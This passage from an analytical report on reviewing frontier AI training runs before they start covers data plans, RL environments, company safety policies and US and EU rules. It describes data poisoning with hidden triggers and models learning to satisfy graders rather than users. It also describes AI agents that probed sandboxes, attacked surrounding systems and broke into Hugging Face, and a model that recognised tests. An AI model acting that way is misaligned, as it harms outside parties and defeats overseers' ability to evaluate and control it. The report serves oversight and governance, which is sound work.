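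This changes which checks are worth doing. If the documents in the example average 1,000 tokens, there are 40 billion of them. Staff who read a million at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding any of 250 poisoned ones. Exempting sources that make up less than 0.1% of the data would be worse still, because sources of nearly 40 billion tokens, about 95,000 times what the attack needed, would go unchecked.

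The company should rank its sources by who can write to them. A small website that anyone can edit deserves more scrutiny than a trillion tokens of old books from a library. For sources that anyone can edit, the company could compare copies from different dates and hold back recent changes until someone has checked them. It could also search the whole dataset for unusual phrases that recur in unrelated documents, which is much more likely to find a trigger than reading documents at random.

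Souly and colleagues point out that developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. These datasets are small enough to check closely. The plan should record who wrote each batch.

Each fingerprint in the example plan is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Fingerprints can prove that the training data is the same data the reviewers approved, but not that the data was clean when the company copied it.

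### Training environments and reward rules

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, which do not exist before the run. The environments and reward rules are the closest thing to a dataset that reviewers can inspect beforehand. A plan that omits them leaves out the stage in which the coding model will learn to work for days without supervision.

A reward rule can only reward what it measures. Suppose a repair task gives a point when all the tests pass. A model can earn the point by repairing the program or by finding out what the tests check and satisfying only that, and the rule reinforces both approaches. If the task is impossible, only the second approach can earn the point.

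Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed environments showed how severe the resulting behaviour can be. A model may also learn a general habit of pursuing reward and apply it to tasks whose rules have no flaw. This habit is hard to detect because the same work usually satisfies both the grader and the user, so good work reveals little about which of them the model is trying to satisfy.

The company could test for this habit by writing tasks in which the response the grader would score highest is clearly not the one the user wants, and giving them to checkpoints from before and after a reinforcement-learning stage. If the later checkpoints give the high-scoring response more often, the model is probably learning the habit during that stage.

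Adding more kinds of task will not necessarily prevent it, because seeking reward is a strategy that can work in any environment.

As a simplified example, suppose a developer can run 100,000 attempts, split evenly across environments. With 10 environments, the model gets 10,000 attempts in which to learn a trick that works in only one of them. With 1,000 environments, it gets 100. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 100,000 attempts in both cases, so going from 10 to 1,000 environments makes the habit 100 times more valuable relative to any single trick.

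Variety also favours honest general skills, such as reading instructions carefully, and this arithmetic cannot show whether a model would learn those skills faster than it would learn to satisfy the grader by other means. Developers need not train on fewer kinds of task, but they should reward honest work at least as much as those other means. Reviewers should be wary of a company that presents the number of its environments as evidence of safety.

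For each group of environments, the plan should state:

- the task, and whether it has a permitted solution
- the tools, files and network connections the model can reach
- exactly what earns reward, and what loses it
- who built the environment, and who tried to cheat in it
- what the model should do if it gets stuck.

The last item could have mattered a great deal at OpenAI, where agents went looking for files that their tasks required but that were missing from their sandboxes. The coding company could give partial reward for accurately reporting that a task is impossible. It would have to include some tasks that look impossible but aren't, or the model might learn to give up.

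Flawed environments are far more common than poisoned documents, so random inspection is much better at finding them. If reviewers inspect 300 of the company's 20,000 environments at random and find no way to cheat, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% have flaws they would recognise. If 10% were flawed, similar to the share Anthropic's staff flagged in April, reviewers would expect to find about 30.

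A flaw rate of even 1% would mean 200 flawed environments, and a model may find flaws that people miss. So the company should also run an older model in every environment and read the attempts that earned unexpectedly high rewards. It also needs to inspect each of the 500 hacking exercises, because a habit of cheating in hacking tasks could do the most damage outside the company.

### Held-out tests and changes to the plan

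The capability forecast depends on 100 simulated networks that must not appear in the model's training data. If descriptions of them get into the pretraining data, or close copies appear among the hacking exercises, the model may score well through memorization. The company should search the pretraining data and the exercises for matches before the run, and keep the networks on a system that the training team can't access.

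A test can also leak through its scores, without anyone copying it. If the training team sees the score every week and adjusts its environments to change it, the score gradually stops measuring the model's ability on unfamiliar networks. The testers could detect this by keeping another 30 networks that only they know about, because the gap between the model's scores on the two sets would grow.

Filters create a similar problem. O'Brien and colleagues took their filter's suspicious terms from documents published alongside the test they later used to evaluate it, which may have made the filter look somewhat better than it would on hazardous text in general. The coding company should have one group design the filter and another write the questions that test it.

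Most data plans will change during a long run. The K2 Team changed its mixture partway through pretraining, and a company may add environments every week. The reviewers' approval would be meaningless if the plan could then change freely, but reviewing every change would overwhelm them, so they could approve ranges in advance, such as letting the share of code vary by up to a tenth. They would still need to approve a new type of data, a different model writing synthetic text, a looser filter or a new reward rule.

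The record of changes should link each change to the checkpoints before and after it. If the hacking score jumps from 15 to 30 within a week, the company can see what the model trained on that week, return to the checkpoint from before the jump, and remove the likely cause before continuing.

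## What developers have done before training

No major developer appears to have published a full set of these documents for a frontier run. Outsiders have to judge the companies by their published policies and by a few occasions in 2026 when a company held back training and explained why.

Sixteen companies made the broadest promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Zhipu AI of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

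The words "as appropriate" apply to training but not to deployment, and each company decides what they mean. A company that had never reviewed a run in advance could say that none of its runs had needed it. The promise not to develop a model is harder to evade, because a company has to assess a model's risks to know whether to abandon it. But testing a half-trained model could be enough, so this promise doesn't require an assessment before the run either.

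The signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks. If a company had a firm rule about reviewing training runs before they start, it would probably appear in that company's framework.

### What triggers a review under company policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have reduced the risk far enough. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI requires such safeguards during development too, "irrespective of deployment plans". An internal group of safety leaders recommends what to do and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

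The Critical rule covers models that OpenAI never intends to release, which a release review would miss. However, it applies to a model that already exists. The coding company forecast a 27% chance that its model would cross the hacking threshold. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the company could start the run without the extra safeguards and would need them only when a checkpoint reached the threshold.

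Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report explains how Anthropic decided "whether to continue AI development and deployment in light of the risks". Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual model if it releases one significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

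A training run can fit between these dates. Suppose Anthropic published one report on 1 January and the next six months later. The example run needs about three months of pretraining and four weeks of reinforcement learning, so it could start on 10 January and finish in early May, and staff could be using the model by the end of that month. The first analysis of the new model that the policy requires might then appear in June or July.

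Anthropic may well review its runs privately. The policy gives a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving "relevant" decisions about development, but doesn't specify that starting a run is one of them.

Other large developers' 2025 frameworks have the same gap. Google DeepMind promised to review the safety case before launching a model that had reached a critical capability level, and before large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached its critical level. It has since replaced that framework with one that relies mainly on assessment before deployment and monitoring in operation to control a misbehaving model. Microsoft came closest to an early review, but its checks would begin only after the training run had started. Its staff were to look for signs of dangerous capability during pretraining, after pretraining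 and before deployment, and the company promised to pause development if it found a risk it could not mitigate.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic previously made a stronger commitment. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

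Two other parts of the 2023 policy resembled a pre-run review. Anthropic promised to define the tests for the next level by the time it had a model at the current one, so that it would know what to look for before it trained something stronger. It also had to build a sixfold buffer into its tests, so that a model that passed should stay below the threshold even with six times as much effective compute. In practice this was a rough forecast of the next run's capabilities. Anthropic tested again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so the buffer was half as large again as the interval between tests.

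| Version | In force from | Change that matters for a planned run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if the next level's safeguards are not ready; define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A case that models are far from the thresholds replaces preset tests; informal estimates replace the sixfold buffer |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Ends the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
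| 3.0 | February 2026 | Risk Reports and public safety goals replace the unconditional promise to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Confirms that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks it should |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Lets a Risk Report describe the position up to 30 days before publication |

Anthropic gave practical reasons for the changes to testing. It found that preset tests might miss new risks or set off false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It did not think anyone could yet say with confidence how large a buffer should be. It said it dropped the promise to define the next level's tests because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Instead, it planned to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it strengthened its safeguards.

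The company had also struggled to follow its own rules, and its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists where it fell short in the first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as giving it several tries, and the tests in one subject were not designed to provide the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The delay hardly matters, but the missing buffer is more serious because the buffer was the part of the policy that dealt with the next model.

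These are good reasons not to fix tests years ahead. Tests can go out of date quickly. For example, OpenAI's models solved AISI's hardest simulated network the first time it was used. The reasons are much weaker for a single training run, because a company can write its tests in October for a run that starts in January, then write new ones for the next run.

Anthropic dropped the promise to pause for a different reason, which it calls a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others kept training and deploying models with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for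 the whole industry, and it lists the strictest measures only as recommendations.

Critics reply that a company can now justify almost any run. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez objects that each AI company sets its own limits, evaluates its own models and can change the limits whenever it likes. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find this out or why it would then stop.

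A promise to pause for as long as necessary, whatever rivals do, could leave a careful company too far behind to compete without making anyone safer. But Anthropic could have kept a smaller promise, such as not starting a run until it had written down the safeguards the run needed and checked that they worked. That might delay a run by weeks, and a company with a lead of a few months would still be ahead.

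#### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Anthropic's current policy contains two commitments to delay development. Both apply only to what it calls highly capable models, meaning models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

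Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic would then only "strongly consider" a pause. Mathur reports that Amodei describes the leading US companies as often only a few months apart, so a clear lead also seems unlikely soon. The policy therefore requires a delay mainly when Anthropic could wait without losing much ground to its rivals.

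Anthropic may already have a model of this kind. The threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research and seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed it. METR's central estimate is roughly a doubling, but its range of about 1.3 to 3 times is too wide to settle the question. If Anthropic agreed with Cotra, it would have to get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covered the model, but this requirement alone would not delay a training run.

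### OpenAI's Critical rule in use

OpenAI applied its Critical rule for the first time in August 2026. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming model Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Eleven days later, many training and testing jobs were still waiting for staff to move them to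 more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

The company acted while it was still unsure of the rating, which is a sensible way to use a threshold when test results are uncertain. It did not confirm the rating until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), so waiting for confirmation would have left Astra under the weaker rules for more than three weeks.

The evidence for the rating was strong by then. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have learned about those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and went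 from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

All of this evidence came from a model that OpenAI had already trained. OpenAI has not published any forecast from before Astra's training that the model might reach Critical. With such a forecast, the company could have moved the jobs to secure systems ahead of time, and fewer jobs would have had to stop.

#### Which pauses the rule caused

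OpenAI restricted several kinds of work that summer, for overlapping reasons. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Fairly soon, it restored a limited way to run code, then checked each job before letting it resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning also followed the incident. On 18 August, OpenAI attributed its general slowdown to both the incident and the finding about Astra, but on 1 September it linked the two-week pause only to the incident.

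The two-week pause might well have happened without a written rule, so the rule's clearest effect was on the Astra work that failed the new security requirements. OpenAI cited the framework and paused that work within a day of its finding.

OpenAI's hold on its largest planned reinforcement-learning run looks most like a pre-run review. During the hold, staff gathered evidence of alignment from smaller runs. The large run, for future versions of Astra, went ahead on 28 August after new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at that point.

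OpenAI's accounts leave some doubt about whether this was a review before training or a pause during it. In August it called the run "planned", which suggests that training had not begun, but in September it wrote that it had "restarted" a run it had previously paused. It published neither the plan for the run nor the evidence that led it to end the hold.

OpenAI did publish results for Astra itself. It gave models some of the hardest hacking tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face break-in to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Reviewers of the next run should treat this large improvement with some caution, because Rodriguez reports that, according to safety testers, Astra could tell it was in a test about half the time. She adds that the testers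 told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway.

OpenAI also now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Previously, it concentrated monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and did not cover every training run that used tools. Reviewers can use the plan to check this requirement before training starts, without forecasting what the model will be able to do.

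#### How firm the rule is

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company decides what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written at the time of the revision, objected that the framework did not specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". The critique welcomed the greater attention to misalignment during internal use. Its objection still applies to the August hold, because OpenAI never said how much evidence of alignment would be enough to proceed.

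Rodriguez points out that OpenAI also added a provision in 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. So far the company has done the opposite, slowing the training of a new model because of cybersecurity concerns. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that OpenAI had always intended to act if capabilities advanced faster than safety. Altman wanted the whole industry to adopt shared standards but did not wait for them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the slowdown might be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

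It is less clear who inside OpenAI would apply the rule next time. According to ETV Bharat, the Financial Times reported that the company had dissolved its central team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each type of risk reported to its head of safety.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023. The company said it was adding alignment and security safeguards earlier in development and would require stronger safeguards than before when it scaled up post-training. If the new framework ties those safeguards to the size of a planned reinforcement-learning stage, its requirements will apply before a dangerous model exists.

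### Anthropic's delayed run

The clearest public case of a major developer waiting before training is Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic had already mentioned it in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. Anthropic wrote there that it had recently chosen to delay a new base model by more than a month to protect its weights better against theft.

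Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that Amodei's broader reason for the delay is that the ability to build more powerful AI should not advance faster than the means of keeping it under human control. Anthropic wanted time to test how models behave, strengthen protections against dangerous uses and understand the risks before training a new generation.

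Anthropic described the work in some detail. According to Mathur, it has:

- set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive training, and plans to move more of its research into similar ones
- found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems
- started replacing software from outside suppliers with its own
- begun improving its reinforcement-learning environments and pretraining data, to make models better aligned.

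Most of this has to happen before a run to be fully useful. A thief could copy the weights from an insecure cluster in the first month, and better pretraining data can't help a model that has already finished pretraining. Anthropic's staff reassignments are also some evidence that the delay is real. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that handle pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Many of these people would presumably have been working on the next model.

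Anthropic has introduced a check on the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances. A design that makes training cheaper by moving reasoning out of readable text would be hard to reverse after months of pretraining, so developers should decide whether to use it before the run. The check could be strict or a formality, and no advance is publicly known to have failed it.

#### What would end the delay

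Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It has told the public what work it is doing but not what result would be good enough. The number of repairs is not an adequate measure, because 18,000 fixed issues could leave 200 or 20,000 others. A more useful condition would be that hired attackers, given a month and an employee's level of access, fail to get the weights out of the new cluster. Outsiders could then ask whether the test had taken place and who had run it.

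Tech Trenches goes further and asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened. Nobody else saw the original November date or will see the run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is finished. Tech Trenches still believes that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is therefore better evidence of the delay than the essay, though it doesn't show how well Anthropic has used the time.

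Opinions also differ about how much the delay matters. Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. According to Scripps News, he called the company's holdups in launching models, both internally and commercially, "costly delays". Tech Trenches replies that the products that earn money this quarter came out on time, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement. The share price is weak evidence either way, since index funds had to buy the stock that day.

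In December 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals haven't stopped. Even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date, the delay will have been worthwhile if the new clusters prevent the theft of one frontier model.

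Anthropic also announced a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. Security and alignment work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as safety research. The two are hard to separate, since a better way to score a model's answers could serve both.

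Anthropic argues against fixed promises and warns in its policy that a developer that pauses alone may fall behind. Yet it chose to wait alone, at a time that suited it. The delay complicates Anthropic's argument but is consistent with it, because a six-week delay that a company can end at will is far less risky for it than an open-ended obligation. Because the delay was voluntary, outsiders can't count on the company to wait again.

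### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to keep models from gaining unintended access to other systems.
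2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord goes beyond the Seoul commitments by covering training without the words "as appropriate", so a company that monitored its models only before release would not be following it. It also names people who should check the controls. However, the layers Mascellino describes begin during training, and none of them requires anyone to examine a plan before the run starts. The auditor could therefore find no fault with a company's monitoring without considering whether the company should have started the runs.

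The agreement creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law, and agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Those meetings could produce a shared standard for reviews before training, which would partly address Anthropic's complaint that a careful company has to act alone.

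### Public decisions and private reviews

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic made at least five decisions that held training back.

| Decision | Public evidence | Before or during training |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pauses its riskier reinforcement-learning environments after the July incidents | Its own account | During |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks | Its own account | During |
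| OpenAI pauses Astra work that fails its new security requirements | Its own account, from the day after the finding | During |
| OpenAI holds its largest reinforcement-learning run until 28 August | Its own account | Unclear |
| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run to January | Amodei's essay and the prospectus | Before |

The companies have documented these decisions much better than the reviews behind them. Nobody outside the companies has seen a threat model, a capability forecast or a set of stopping conditions for any of the runs involved. Thorough documents may exist, and companies have good reasons to keep parts of them secret. But outsiders can't tell whether a decision followed a careful review or was made hastily by a few executives.

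Four of the five decisions also came soon after a model had broken into someone else's systems or had done alarmingly well on hacking tests. They are good evidence that companies will interrupt training when a real model worries them, but little evidence of whether a written plan could worry them enough to do so. According to Amodei, no particular incident prompted the fifth decision, Anthropic's January delay, though it followed a summer of break-ins across the industry.

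No major developer is known to have cancelled a planned frontier run because of a review. OpenAI stopped training the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, but only after the damage was done. Other companies may have cancelled runs without saying so, since they gain little by announcing a model they decided not to build.

The known cases also can't show how often a review changes anything. Companies announce delays, but a review that ends in approval usually leaves no public record, so companies might be delaying one run in three or one in 50. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review published how many proposals it questioned and how many it supported. An AI company could similarly publish how many large runs it approved, changed, delayed and cancelled, without revealing anything about its methods.

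## What laws have required before training

No US or EU law required OpenAI or Anthropic to get permission to start a training run in 2026, so they made their own decisions about holding back training. Governments have mostly asked for information, and their rules differ most in when it is due. Suppose the coding company settles the plan for its run on 20 October, starts pretraining on 10 January, lets staff use the finished model from late May and releases it in August. Depending on the law, a regulator might first learn about the run in November, January or the summer.

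### US federal rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government about training they had only planned. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a powerful general-purpose model. The company had to report:

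- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights, and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done about them.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the requirement applied to clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, which could perform 10^26 operations in about a month at 40% of their peak speed. The coding company's 30,000 chips can perform only 3 × 10^19 operations a second, so the company would not have had to report its cluster.

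#### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would email the department on the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing any training run above 10^26 FLOP that they planned for the next six months. Commerce would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days.

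Despite the six-month warning period, the quarterly calendar allowed a run to start before notice of it was due. The coding company settled its plan on 20 October, five days after the October deadline. Its next notice would be due on 15 January, five days after pretraining began. If it then took the full 30 days to answer, Commerce would get the details more than a third of the way through pretraining. Commerce could argue that the company had been planning the run well before 20 October. A simpler rule would require notice a fixed number of days before any large run starts.

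It is also unclear whether the example run would have counted, because it passes 10^26 FLOP only when its reinforcement-learning stage is included. The proposal's definition of training covered both stages, but it did not specify whether a developer should add their compute together.

Commerce's questions had to cover the order's three subjects, along with other matters of safety, reliability and national security. The department could therefore ask for a threat model or a capability forecast, but nothing guaranteed that it would. It also had no power to delay a run until it received the answers.

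The proposed section set no penalty of its own. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplying the armed forces, which allows a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilfully refusing to provide information. The fine would be too small to deter a company training a frontier model, though the prison term might deter its executives.

Another objection, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, was that the order stretched that law, which was meant for boosting production and stockpiling goods. Commerce argued that defence companies would need reliable and secure models, and it cited a clause that lets the president collect information for studies of industrial capacity. That is a reasonable defence of a survey, but it would have been a much weaker basis for ordering a company to delay a training run.

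#### What replaced it

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Commerce had not finalised its rule, so the quarterly notices never began. In September 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* had predicted that these notices would develop into compulsory risk assessments, and eventually into approval by regulators, as with rocket launches.

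The nearest replacement, Executive Order 14409, came in June 2026 and concerns the end of development (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. They can also ask whether a model still under development qualifies. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or advance clearance, even for development, so companies can legally decline to take part.

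Biden's order went further than this one in reviewing training runs in advance, because it was compulsory and covered plans. The law firm analysis *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (Crowell & Moring) describes this order as broader than Biden's and as the furthest the federal government has gone into the AI market, which may be true of testing finished models.

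The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary scheme could miss risks if major developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. Participation seems to be the smallest of these problems. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed by May to let a Commerce Department centre test models before release. The centre had already completed more than 40 assessments. The definition was harder for outsiders to judge because the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

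The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary, but it now has deadlines. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They want the independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

### The European Union

Among the laws now in force, the EU's AI Act has the clearest deadline that can fall before training. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The coding company knows on 20 October that its model will pass this threshold, so its notice would be due by 3 November, more than two months before the run. According to the Act's preamble, developers can tell early whether a model will cross the threshold because they allocate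 computing power in advance.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 tell developers to estimate total compute before the large pretraining run begins. A developer can work from its chips and their running time, or use the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. It should include the compute used to generate its own synthetic training data, and it must believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A run planned at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore end up at 1.04 × 10^25, so its developer would be wise to notify the Commission anyway.

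The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, and the developer may add an argument that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The notice doesn't have to include a threat model or explain why the developer wants to train the model. The developer can start the run without waiting for a reply.

#### Documents about the model and its data

Annex XI of the Act requires much more detail. The developer must document the tasks the model is meant to perform, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the training optimises for. It must also record where the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and how much compute and energy the training used. This documentation covers much of what an intended-use statement and a data plan would contain.

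The timing of this duty makes it less useful for a pre-run review. The developer must keep these documents up to date and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request, but the duty applies to models it places on the market. The coding company could finish the documents in August, when its filtering choices would be eight months old and very expensive to change.

The public summary of training content is also due by release. In the Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the domains that contributed most, up to the top 10%. Smaller companies can list fewer. An author could check the summary to see whether a developer had copied a particular website, but a biosecurity reviewer would learn little from it, because a list of domains doesn't show which pages the developer filtered out.

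#### The Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code's chapter on safety and security comes closest to a pre-run review. A developer that signs must write a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. For the coding company, the deadline would be 1 December, almost six weeks before training.

The framework has to define levels of risk and the points during development when the company will run extra tests. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached. A regulator can read this rough capability forecast before the model exists. Signatories also promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

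The detailed report on an individual model, with its risk analysis and test results, isn't due until about the time of release. A company could therefore have an approved framework, notify the Commission on time and start the run without having written a threat model for it.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, which gives it a much stronger reason to comply than the American rules do. But the Commission has no power to approve a training run in advance, and its power to punish developers for what happens during one is now disputed.

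#### The dispute over testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model is placed on the market. This appears to conflict with a duty to give notice before training, and with the Commission's view that a model's lifecycle begins at pretraining. The two can be reconciled if the duties apply from the start of training only to models that a company intends to sell or otherwise offer in the EU. The hardest case is the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI did not intend to release it and the duties would not cover its training on this reading.

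OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office later found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. It sent both companies formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

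*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's scope, with some arguing that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

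The official's reading fits the Act's purpose better than it fits the wording. The Act ties a developer's duties to placing a model on the market, and a break-in does not offer the model to customers. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that does not seem to help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose to gather data, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

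The Commission may have a better argument. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. This argument would be most convincing for a model that its developer later sold in the EU, because its training and testing would then be part of the lifecycle of a product that the Act covers. It would be less convincing for a model that its developer never deliberately released.

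Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, though the Commission said in early December that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. An investigation could worsen relations with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

Even if the Commission wins, under the official's reading the Act would apply only after a model had escaped. OpenAI would still not have had to send anyone a plan for training its research model. The EU could close this gap by requiring notice of any run above the threshold that takes place in the EU or belongs to a company selling models there, whether or not the developer plans to sell the resulting model.

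### US states

#### California's vetoed bill

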